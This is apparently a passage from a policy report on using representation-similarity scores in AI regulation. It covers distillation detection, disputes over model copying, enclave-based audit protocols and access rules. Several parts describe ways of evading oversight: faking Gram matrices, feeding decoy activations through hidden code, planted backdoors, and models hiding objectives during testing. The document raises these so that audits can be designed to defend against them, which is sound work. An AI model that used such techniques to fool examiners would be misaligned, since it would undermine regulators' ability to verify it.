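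The subtraction matters because some teachers write text that any model finds easy to predict. Without it, the test never identified the teacher when it was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. The test with subtraction picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues had trained themselves. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough. The test also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven real models known to have learned from R1's outputs.

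In these tests, one of the candidates was the teacher, but an investigator usually can't assume that and has to allow for the possibility that none of them was. Rawat and colleagues handle this by requiring the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin, which they set using calibration models with known teachers. When the calibration models included other students of the same teacher, the test detected 13 of the 19 cases and never wrongly identified a model as the teacher. All six misses involved Llama-3.3-70B, the only one of the three teachers that doesn't write out its reasoning. When the calibration models included no students of the true teacher and that teacher was missing from the list of candidates, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

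The test also needs the teacher's full reasoning. Given only R1's final answers, it did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven real models. Companies that sell closed reasoning models often hide the reasoning or show only a summary, partly to make copying harder. This also makes it harder for an outsider to prove copying, though the company that owns the teacher may have the full text.

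Rawat and colleagues applied the test to three open questions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was closest to DeepSeek-R1, which had appeared two months earlier. DeepSeek-R1 was close to OpenAI's o1 and to an early version of QwQ. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, they had no suitable earlier model and used GPT-2 XL instead, so that result means little. They call all three results preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

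None of these scores says how often an innocent model would look guilty in a particular case. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, argue that enforcement needs exactly this, and estimate it by training the innocent models themselves. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-7B and their suspects were versions of Llama-3.2-3B. They trained 50 "shadow" copies of the Llama model on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers from elsewhere. Then they computed a statistic for each model that is higher the more it resembles the first group. The p-value is

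p = (1 + number of independent shadows scoring at least as high as the suspect) / 51

With 50 independent shadow models, the p-value can't go below about 0.02. The test flagged every distilled suspect model and none of the independent ones. Single examples distinguished the two groups poorly, with an AUC of at most 0.67, but adding up the results from 500 examples separated them completely.

Chen and Du acknowledge that training 100 shadow models may be too expensive at frontier scale. Their method also assumes that the investigator knows how the suspect model was trained and has some of the questions it was trained on, for instance from the teacher's usage logs. The independent models in their test learned from plain reference answers, so Chen and Du did not test the method on a model that had learned to reason from a different teacher or from its own attempts. Such a model might resemble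 the distilled group without having seen the teacher's outputs, and an innocent model that comes under suspicion is most likely to be of this kind.

### Accusations in public

Companies have already argued over evidence from inside their models, though so far mostly over weights. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) based the charge on patterns in the models' parameters. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the correlation between the two models' attention parameters was 0.927, and Huawei's published code still contained a Qwen copyright notice.

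Huawei's research lab replied that the model was not "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had designed the architecture itself and trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The copyright notice suggests that Huawei reused some code, but it could have done so without reusing the weights. The 0.927 score is hard to judge without knowing how high independently trained models of similar design can score.

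Whether one model was derived from another mattered in a South Korean government contest to build national AI models, because entrants had to train theirs from scratch. On January 1, 2026, the head of Sionic AI claimed that one entry, Upstage's Solar Open 100B, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he cited a 96.8% similarity in parts of the models' LayerNorm parameters, the learned factors by which a model rescales each unit.

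Upstage responded the next day with a live session for about 70 people from industry and government. According to Digital Today, it disclosed training logs and saved checkpoints at the session. Its chief executive argued that these parameters look alike in any two language models. On January 3 the accuser apologised for going public before checking further.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains the mistake. LayerNorm factors are nearly all positive, so any two lists of them have a high cosine similarity. Subtracting each list's average removes this effect.

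| Pair | Raw cosine | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM (the accusation) | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 (fine-tuned from GLM) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM and Phi-3.5-MoE (unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Before the correction, the unrelated Microsoft model Phi looked more like a copy of GLM than Solar did. Comparisons with one known derivative and one unrelated model were enough to show that the original figure was not evidence of copying. Sionic AI does not claim that the new figures prove independence, because LayerNorm makes up a tiny fraction of the weights. It recommends further tests with methods such as REEF, but given the later re-test, REEF could well have produced another false alarm.

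Naver Cloud, another entrant in the same contest, faced a similar charge with a different outcome. Newsspace (2026) reports that the part of its model that processes images, the vision encoder, had a cosine similarity of 99.51% with the encoder of Alibaba's Qwen. The correlation, which subtracts the averages, was still about 99%. Naver acknowledged using Qwen's encoder, and the government ruled that its entry failed the originality requirement, according to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*.

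Nobody disputed where the encoder's weights came from, and Naver's defence was about the rules. According to SemiAnalysis, the encoder is a separate network that feeds the main language model, and the government clarified only after the submissions that such components also had to be trained from scratch.

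## What would a company have to hand over, and how could it be checked?

For most of the standard measures, a company would only have to hand over a Gram matrix, the table of inner products between its model's activations for each pair of probe inputs. It could keep its weights and raw activations private, though the matrix reveals nearly as much as the activations do. Anyone can make up a Gram matrix, so a regulator would also need proof of which model produced it.

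### Which scores need only Gram matrices

Two models with activations X and Z have Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = ZZᵀ. Harvey and colleagues explain that infinitely many activation matrices share the same K, but all are rotations or reflections of one another. An examiner who has K and L can therefore compute any similarity measure that doesn't change when either model's activations are rotated or reflected.

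| Measure | Formula | Version of K and L |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) × tr(L²)) | Centred |
| Squared Procrustes distance | tr K + tr L − 2 tr[(K^½ L K^½)^½] | Centred |
| Normalised Procrustes similarity | tr[(K^½ L K^½)^½] / √(tr K × tr L) | Centred |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | distance = √(Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ), then correlate with the same for L | Either |
| RSA, cosine distance | distance = 1 − Kᵢⱼ / √(KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ), then correlate with the same for L | Uncentred |

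As before, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. K^½ is the matrix square root, which gives K when multiplied by itself.

The Procrustes rows are equivalent to the earlier formula, which used the singular values of XᵀZ. Let A = K^½Z. Then AAᵀ = K^½LK^½, and AᵀA = ZᵀKZ = (XᵀZ)ᵀ(XᵀZ). These two products have the same non-zero eigenvalues, which are the squares of the non-zero singular values of XᵀZ, so adding up their square roots gives the sum of the singular values. For the square and the diamond, the eigenvalues are 36 and 4, so the sum is 6 + 2 = 8, as before.

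The company should submit the uncentred matrix, because cosine distance depends on where zero is, and centring moves the zero point. The examiner can centre the matrix later by subtracting each row's and each column's average and adding back the overall average, but nobody can recover the uncentred matrix from a centred one without more information.

Debiased CKA, null calibration and neighbour overlap also need only Gram matrices. So does the linear-map test for added noise, because a standard form of regression uses only inner products.

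Gram matrices are not enough for PWCCA, for stitching, or for RSA in its original form, which uses correlation distance. They also don't include the weights or the units' positions, so in a dispute over copying, a regulator would have to arrange to compare the weights themselves.

With 10,000 probe inputs, the Gram matrix has 100 million entries and takes about 400 MB at four bytes each. It is symmetric, so the company needs to submit only half of it. The raw activations of a layer of width 4,096 would take only about 164 MB, so the Gram matrix saves no space, but it does hide the model's coordinates. With 100,000 inputs, it grows to 40 GB, and the matrix square roots take about a thousand times as much work as with 10,000.

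### What the matrix gives away

Anyone with K can factor it to get activations that differ from the real ones only by a rotation or reflection. A company that hands over K therefore reveals everything about how that layer arranges those inputs except the numbering and direction of its units.

K can reveal the layer's width. A matrix built from d columns has at most d non-zero eigenvalues. With 10,000 inputs and a width of 4,096, at least 5,904 eigenvalues are zero apart from rounding error, and the drop after number 4,096 may be easy to spot. The number of clearly non-zero eigenvalues gives only a minimum width, because some directions may be unused or too faint to tell apart from rounding error. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives hidden width as an example of sensitive intellectual property that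 an evaluator might work out. It also notes that evaluators can sometimes infer width from a model's output probabilities, so it may not be much of a secret.

Using fewer inputs than units hides the width. Debiased CKA loses little accuracy as a result, since its chance variation is still only about 0.0007 with 2,000 inputs. But the linear-map test can't be used, because it needs many more inputs than units.

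A leak to a competitor would do more harm than disclosure to the regulator. A rival with the matrix and the probe inputs could train its own model to represent those inputs with the same pattern of similarities. A developer would need the same information to fake similarity, so neither company in a comparison should see the other's matrix.

Releasing only the final score is safer. Each CKA score shows only how similar K is to one other matrix. To reconstruct K for 10,000 inputs, someone would need about 50 million scores against reference matrices they chose.

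### Why a matrix on its own proves nothing

Every symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues is the Gram matrix of some set of activations. A company could submit a Gram matrix from an older or smaller model, or make one up.

A company that knew the reference matrix could even choose its score without training a model. The matrices K and L for the square and the diamond have a CKA of 0.78. Mixing nine parts K with one part L gives a valid Gram matrix that scores 0.96 against K, and other proportions can give any score between 0.78 and 1.

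Checking the matrix alone would catch only careless fakes. The regulator needs a record that ties the matrix to the specific weights, inputs and program that produced it.

### A protocol

A secure enclave can produce such a record. It is a protected area of a processor whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure for testing a company's model in an enclave without showing the company the test questions or the tester the weights. Adapted to similarity scores, it might run as follows:

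1. The company registers a hash of the weights of every version it serves. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the hash.
2. The regulator draws the probe inputs and the layer at random, and registers a hash of the inputs.
3. Both sides approve the code that will run the model, record the activations and compute the Gram matrix.
4. The enclave starts up. Its chip hashes each piece of software as it loads and signs the list with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This signed statement is called an attestation. The regulator compares the hashes with those of the approved software before sending anything.
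5. The company sends its weights and the regulator sends the inputs, both encrypted. The enclave hashes the weights and stops if the result doesn't match the registered hash.
6. The enclave computes the Gram matrix and encrypts it for a second enclave, which receives the other company's matrix and computes the scores.
7. The scores come out, along with their chance baselines and a signed record of all the hashes.
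8. A second examiner repeats the run with the same inputs, and then with fresh ones.

Steps 3 to 5 mostly follow Trask and colleagues. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes the kind of signed records that step 7 requires, which tie code to hashes of its input and output. Because step 6 uses a second enclave, the two companies' weights never have to be in the same place.

The repeat with the same inputs won't match exactly, because graphics chips can add numbers in a different order on each run, so the protocol should set a tolerance in advance. The repeat with fresh inputs tests whether the conclusion depended on which inputs were chosen.

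A matching hash shows that the enclave ran the registered weights, but not that the company uses the same weights to serve customers. The regulator could send ordinary prompts to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), new techniques may be able to detect significant changes to a model's weights through its public interface, but researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

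The code is another weak point, because a company may want to hide parts of the program that runs its model. Trask and colleagues would allow this if the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave. That protects the regulator's inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the activations are genuine. Hidden code could run the model normally and use approved additions and multiplications to give the examiner a fake activation matrix.

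An examiner who can also change activations could test for decoys, which are activations the model doesn't use to produce its answer. They would take the activations at the chosen layer for one prompt, insert them while the model processes another prompt of the same length, and see whether the answer changes to match the first prompt. If the activations were decoys, the answer would stay the same. This test wouldn't catch a developer who had altered the model's real activations during training in ways that don't affect its outputs.

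An assessor on the company's premises could replace the enclave. They would watch staff load the weights, compute the hash and run the regulator's code. An assessor can also ask questions and look at training logs, which is useful if the issue is where a model came from. However, the assessor would be relying on the company's own machines to report accurately what is running on them, and a second examiner would have to visit to repeat the measurement.

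### How far the technology has come

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tested an early version of the enclave procedure with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, a five-year-old model, and a test set of five rows. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a much more realistic trial, described in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed commercial model, on confidential questions about subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks.

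The Gemini trial examined outputs rather than activations and used a single graphics processor. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, report that they could not open all of the model's code to inspection because rewriting it with public components would have taken too much engineering. They also report that outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash, and that Google's services signed and verified the attestation in a test of Google's own model.

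That last point matters more to a regulator than it did in the pilot, where the main worry was that test questions might leak. An enclave protects against a dishonest cloud provider as long as the provider and the chip maker don't work together. If the company under examination is also the cloud provider and helps to verify the result, the regulator has to trust the company for part of the proof. Using another provider's machines and an independent verifier would be better.

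Some evidence suggests that enclaves can handle activations from a very large model. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), the enclave company Tinfoil describes a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics processors and copied out its activations as it ran. The enclave made this about 33% slower.

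The 33% figure leaves out part of the slowdown. Recording activations forces the software to send instructions to the graphics processors one at a time, which is slow even without an enclave. For another model in the same tests, recording inside an enclave took almost five times as long as running normally outside one. But a regulator would run perhaps 10,000 short inputs once, so even a fivefold slowdown would be manageable.

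In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* judged that confidential testing needed "significant efficiency improvements" before it would be viable for frontier models. The GLM result suggests that was a little pessimistic for a small job like this one, but the result comes from a vendor's blog, and the test put no secrets at risk because GLM's weights were public. Models with trillions of parameters would need many machines, each with its own attestation. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a design for examining models' internals in this way. It says the enclaves are ready for use, but the tools for reading the internals still have to be built and tested.

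Legal agreements and code review may delay a comparison more than the computing does. Trask and colleagues found that these were the main bottleneck, and a comparison between two companies would need both at each company.

### Access by agreement

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL) for outside evaluators. At AL1, evaluators can only query the model and get minimal information about it. AL2 adds limited access to internals, including some activations. AL3 gives full access to activations and gradients, and more freedom to retrain the model. A Gram matrix from one layer fits AL2, which Charnock and colleagues call grey-box, although other writers call any access to activations white-box.

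They suggest that AL1 might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. But evaluators would then have no activations to compare in the case where similarity scores are easiest to trust. To use the measures for updates, a regulator would have to ask for a higher level than the risk alone seems to justify. Enclaves would make that request easier to defend.

Security is a reason to limit what companies hand over. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, rates read access to a model's internals as a high risk for both model theft and accidental exposure. That rating covers access to weights as well as activations. It probably overstates the danger of handing over a Gram matrix from one layer, which, unlike stolen weights, isn't a working copy of the model. The report recommends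 safeguards that include enclaves and environments that don't allow data to leave. Google supported the report, which doesn't consider access by government regulators.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier terms. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

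Even when an assessor has employee-like access, outsiders may not be able to check the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. A similarity score might be redacted less often than most findings, because competitors could copy little from a single number. Companies would be more likely to redact the layer, width and examples used to compute it, and without those details outsiders couldn't judge the score.

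OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", who may explain publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

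METR now has people inside two competing companies, so it is perhaps the closest thing to an examiner who could measure both companies' models in the same way. But it is there by invitation, and a comparison would need both companies to agree, so either could refuse if it expected an embarrassing result.

### Access by law

The EU has the clearest legal power to request access to a model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the provider complies with the Act if the documents it has requested are not enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,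 whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026.

Article 92 doesn't mention activations or weights, but its phrase about technical means is probably broad enough to cover a request for Gram matrices, particularly since that would be less intrusive than a request for source code. The Commission would still have to tie the request to compliance or systemic risk, so a commercial dispute over copying would not be enough by itself. To compare two companies' models, the Commission would presumably need grounds for examining each of them.

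Keeping a layer's width secret matters less here, because the Act already requires providers to document their model's architecture and parameter count and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so it would have to show that neither company could learn the other's matrix from the procedure. An enclave would help with that.

Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components where appropriate, according to Hurel and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define what appropriate access means in practice, and they offer their three levels as an interpretation. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators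 of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A similarity measurement might take only hours to run, but agreeing on the measurement code and the layer could easily take that whole week.

In the United States, such access depends mainly on companies' promises. Anthropic says signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Each company can still decide how deep that access goes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI's arrangement plausibly satisfies the Accord even though it falls short of Altman's own pledge.

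State law is binding but has different requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and disclose how they use outside evaluators. It doesn't give the state a right to run its own measurements on a model, so a California regulator who wanted a Gram matrix would need the developer to provide it voluntarily.

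## Which regulatory decisions could rest on these measures?

Similarity scores can help a regulator decide which models to examine more closely, but they can't justify skipping an examination, because a misleading score could lead the regulator to skip a necessary test and let a dangerous model onto the market. If a misleading score instead leads to an unnecessary test, the company loses some time.

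The table ranks six possible uses from the least to the most demanding.

| Decision | Cost of a wrong answer | What a similarity score can contribute | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag an unexpected change between versions | Low, if a flag only leads to more tests | An alarm, but never an all-clear | Repeating safety tests on the new version |
| Open an inquiry into copying | Moderate, since suspicion can hurt a company | A ranking of suspects when weights can't be compared | Comparing weights |
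| Map how alike the industry's models are | Low, if nobody acts on the map alone | A rough description | Counting shared mistakes |
| Apply a safety finding on one model to another | High | A hint about which findings to check first | Repeating the test on the second model |
| Accept that a model is "similarly safe or safer" | High, since the model may escape outside evaluation | A reason for questions if the score is low | Tests of the specific risk |
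| Grant or refuse a licence | Very high in both directions | Almost nothing | Direct tests with known error rates |

### Changes between versions

A hash shows whether two files of weights are identical, but not how different they are. A similarity score between the old and new versions of a model gives a rough idea of the size of the change, and the scores are most stable for comparisons within one company.

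A similarity score could help a regulator apply the EU's Code of Practice by flagging an update that a company considered too minor to report. In the version of the Code that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, if a company deliberately changes a model enough to require a new safety report, it must finish that report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed.

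An examiner could set the threshold by measuring how similar a model's representations are before and after harmless changes, such as a switch in numerical precision, and before and after past updates that went through full testing. A new version that scores below all of them would get extra tests.

A score inside the normal range is weak evidence that nothing important has changed. The heavily retrained Llemma-7B scored much closer to its parent in REEF's tests than ordinary instruct models did to their base versions in the later re-test, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Under the Code, new tools and more computing power at the time of answering can also be material changes, but neither affects the activations on a fixed set of prompts, so CKA would stay at exactly 1.

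Repeating a short set of safety tests after each update gives better evidence than the similarity score, and the Code already calls for companies to run lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life. Adding the score takes little extra work and may reveal a large change that nobody thought to test for.

### Screening for copies

A regulator that suspects copying could use a similarity score to decide whether to open an inquiry. A false alarm at this stage takes up some of the suspected company's staff time and, if the suspicion becomes public, as it did for Upstage, may drive away some customers.

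Because REEF produces so many false alarms at its usual cut-off, a high score should lead only to a confidential comparison of weights. A low score doesn't rule out that one model was derived from the other.

### A map of the industry

A regulator could map how similar the industry's models are, as a warning of shared weaknesses. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 of them. With one model each, there would be 10 to 105 pairs to compare.

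A map of similarity scores would do little harm if it were wrong, as long as nobody acted on it alone. But a regulator could learn little from it about shared failures. In the ReSi benchmark, CKA correlated only moderately with how similarly small language models answered.

Counting shared mistakes is more direct. Suppose two models each get 1,000 of 10,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 100 questions and they will agree on about 82% of all answers. If both are wrong on 600, they will agree on 92%. Shared mistakes are six times as common in the second case, but overall agreement is only ten percentage points higher. To compare safety, the regulator could run the same attacks on every model and count how many succeed against several models. This requires no access to activations.

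Overall agreement is a poor substitute for counting shared mistakes because accurate models agree whenever both are right. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) found this effect when studying whether researchers can use open models to explain closed ones. The study did not count shared mistakes, but its results bear closely on whether a finding about one model holds for another.

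### The same answer for different reasons

The study covered eleven models from four families: Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini. Its main test used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, each of which asks whether a statement about a short passage is true or false. For each question, the researchers recorded a model's log-odds, which measure how strongly it favours "true":

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z · v

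Here z is the model's final representation of the prompt, and v is the vector for "true" minus the vector for "false". The first expression needs only output probabilities, so it works for some closed models too.

The researchers then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how much the log-odds moved. They call this change the sentence's attribution:

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

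where Δz is the change in the representation. A sentence has a large attribution if deleting it moves the representation a long way in a direction that affects the answer.

For each pair of models, they computed r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's can explain. These are the medians across pairs:

| Questions included | Agreement on answers (log-odds) | Agreement on reasons (attributions) |
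|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "true" and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer is "false" and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

*Surrogate Fidelity* (ICML 2026) reports that much of the 0.72 agreement on predictions comes from models getting the right answer. Once that is held fixed, the gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on reasons mostly closes or reverses. The conference abstract makes a stronger claim based on the overall gap, that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement on behaviour. Still, models often do rely on different sentences, since the 0.45 agreement on reasons is far below the 0.91 or more that the researchers got by repeating the measurement. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement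 on reasons fell to 0.17.

The results from inside the open models show more directly that two models can look very alike on an internal measure while relying on different evidence. Attention patterns, which show how much each token draws on the others, had a median agreement of 0.90 between models. But one model's attention predicted almost none of the variation in another's attributions (r² = 0.002). Deleting a sentence moved two models' representations by similar amounts (0.84), but often in directions that affected the answer differently (0.20).

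Some findings transferred fairly well. The researchers used Qwen2.5-14B to guess which sentence of the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the guess was right 82% of the time. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time, and chance was 29%. On the other questions, the guess based on Qwen was right 47% of the time. A regulator could use such a pattern to choose which findings to check first, but 82% is much too low to justify skipping a safety test.

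Chlenski and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed list of answers. They also had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't give users the output probabilities the method needs. A regulator could ask for those probabilities more easily than for activations, and use them to measure directly whether two models respond to the same evidence, though rerunning the original safety test on the second model would usually be simpler.

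### Small models as stand-ins

In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish a small analog of it within one to three months, so that outsiders have a better stand-in for the model. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the frontier model's parameters and a similar architecture. The company would train it on the same data and then distil the larger model into it. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with eight billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget.

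Part of the evidence comes from experiments with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, and found a vector that suppressed it in a model with half a billion parameters. When converted by a learned mapping, the same vector cut the backdoor's success rate from almost 100% to under 5% in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Another group transferred vectors from Llama models with one or three billion parameters to one with eight billion.

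In these tests, the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, but under the proposal it would be 20 to 200 times as large. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite the Platonic representation hypothesis as a reason to expect transfer, but the evidence that models converge on the same overall geometry is disputed.

It is also easier to notice when a tool fails to carry over from the analog to the large model than when a finding does. The company will see if a steering vector doesn't work on the large model, but if researchers find no dangerous behaviour in the analog, nobody can tell whether the same is true of the large model without testing it. The proposal deliberately makes analogs less capable than the original, so an analog's inability to help with a weapon can't show that the frontier model is also unable to help.

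Being from the same family doesn't guarantee that a small model is a good stand-in for a larger one either. In Chlenski and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-0.5B agreed poorly with every other model, including larger Qwen models. It is about 3.6% of the size of Qwen2.5-14B, within the proposed range of 0.5% to 5%. But it was not distilled from the larger model, and half a billion parameters is very small. An analog of a trillion-parameter model would have 5 to 50 billion parameters and might do much better.

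A regulator that adopted the proposal would need to check that each analog resembles its original. CKA could detect a crude substitution, such as an unrelated small model. Agreement on attributions would be a better test, because it measures whether the two models respond to the same parts of a prompt.

### "Similarly safe or safer"

The EU Code's exemption from outside evaluation is the existing rule closest to a similarity test. It covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and it applies to one risk at a time. If a model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly report updates. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company need not publish summaries of its safety documents for such a model.

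Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the new model must meet three conditions:

1. The company doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise than with the reference model.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model never scores higher than the reference model. The Code allows for negligible measurement error and for minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
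3. No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in the risk.

The official PDF and the Future of Life Institute's web version word the clause differently. For the third condition, the PDF lists architectural details, capabilities, tendencies, means of acting and safety measures as examples of relevant differences, while the web version leaves out architecture and means of acting. For the second condition, the web version specifies benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, which the PDF doesn't spell out. A company relying on the clause should work from the PDF.

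A high similarity score would not satisfy any of the three conditions in either version. The second condition also depends on which model is more capable, which CKA can't show. A new model could score close to 1 against the reference and still be better at designing pathogens, in which case the exemption would be wrong.

A low score is slightly more relevant, because the list of differences in the third condition is open-ended. But the difference must be one that could foreseeably increase the risk, and low CKA is weak evidence of that, though it would justify asking the company what changed.

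The reference model may be a weak standard too, since resembling it shows little if nobody assessed it thoroughly. A model that hasn't gone through the Code's full risk assessment can still qualify if it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, and the company has enough information about it and no other reason to doubt its safety.

Under the Code, a company that uses another company's model as the reference is assumed to know enough about it only if it has everything it would need for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. An open model's weights meet only part of this requirement. The company must also allow a wide enough safety margin for whatever it doesn't know, and explain in its report how the model meets each condition.

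The Commission's AI Office, which receives these reports, should therefore give almost no weight to a high similarity score. It would do better to ask for tests of the particular risk, especially because the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might catch a mistake.

### A pass mark for a licence

A regulator might license any model that is similar enough to an approved one. To set the threshold, the regulator would need to know how safe and unsafe models score. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could work on a small scale.

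In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and asks a company to train an image classifier on data that the authority supplies. The authority wants to know whether the company has added a backdoor that assigns some unrelated kind of image to one of the classes. It knows the training recipe, so it trains 14 clean models and 14 with backdoors of its own. It then scores any model by its median distance from the clean ones, and chooses the cut-off that maximises

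J = share of backdoored models caught + share of clean models cleared − 1

A J of 1 means no mistakes, and random guessing gives 0. The method compares outputs rather than hidden activations. The most reliable distance used the logits.

With the settings that Berta and colleagues judged best, J was 0.86 for ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, or two mistakes among the 28 models. J was 1 when the authority asked for networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Even with no false alarms among 14 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also chose the settings using some of the same models, so the results may be better than they would be on new ones.

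The method works because the authority can train its own reference models. Doing the same for a frontier model would take dozens of training runs, each about as expensive as the original, and the company would have to reveal its data and training methods. The authority would also need examples of unsafe models like the ones it fears. Without such a reference set, it would be guessing whether to set the pass mark at 0.8 or 0.9.

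In a licensing decision, missing a backdoor could allow a dangerous model to be released, while a false alarm could keep a safe product off the market and lead to a court case. J gives both mistakes equal weight, though Berta and colleagues note that an authority could use another criterion.

A similarity rule would also encourage companies to copy approved models closely instead of developing new designs, even if those were safer. Any flaw in an approved model would then spread to its copies.

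### Claims that behavioural tests can't settle

Behavioural tests alone may still not be enough. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape control. A model that hides either problem during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it, so more tests of the same kind can't tell them apart.

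Researchers reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, and compared the access needed to gather each one's evidence with the access outside evaluators usually get. They call the difference the "audit gap", and judge that current tools and access can't close it for California's SB 53. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text, and they acknowledge that deciding what access evaluators should be able to get is partly a value judgement.

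Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot with three kinds of internal evidence. Suppose a company says that its model reliably refuses requests for help with bioweapons:

- A linear probe would have to recognise when a prompt calls for refusal. It must reach an AUC of at least 0.95 on new cases.
- Activation patching, which replaces or removes activity in chosen parts of the model, would have to identify components that the refusals depend on. Disabling them must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
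- A before-and-after comparison would have to show that the probe's direction, or the components, emerged during safety training rather than earlier.

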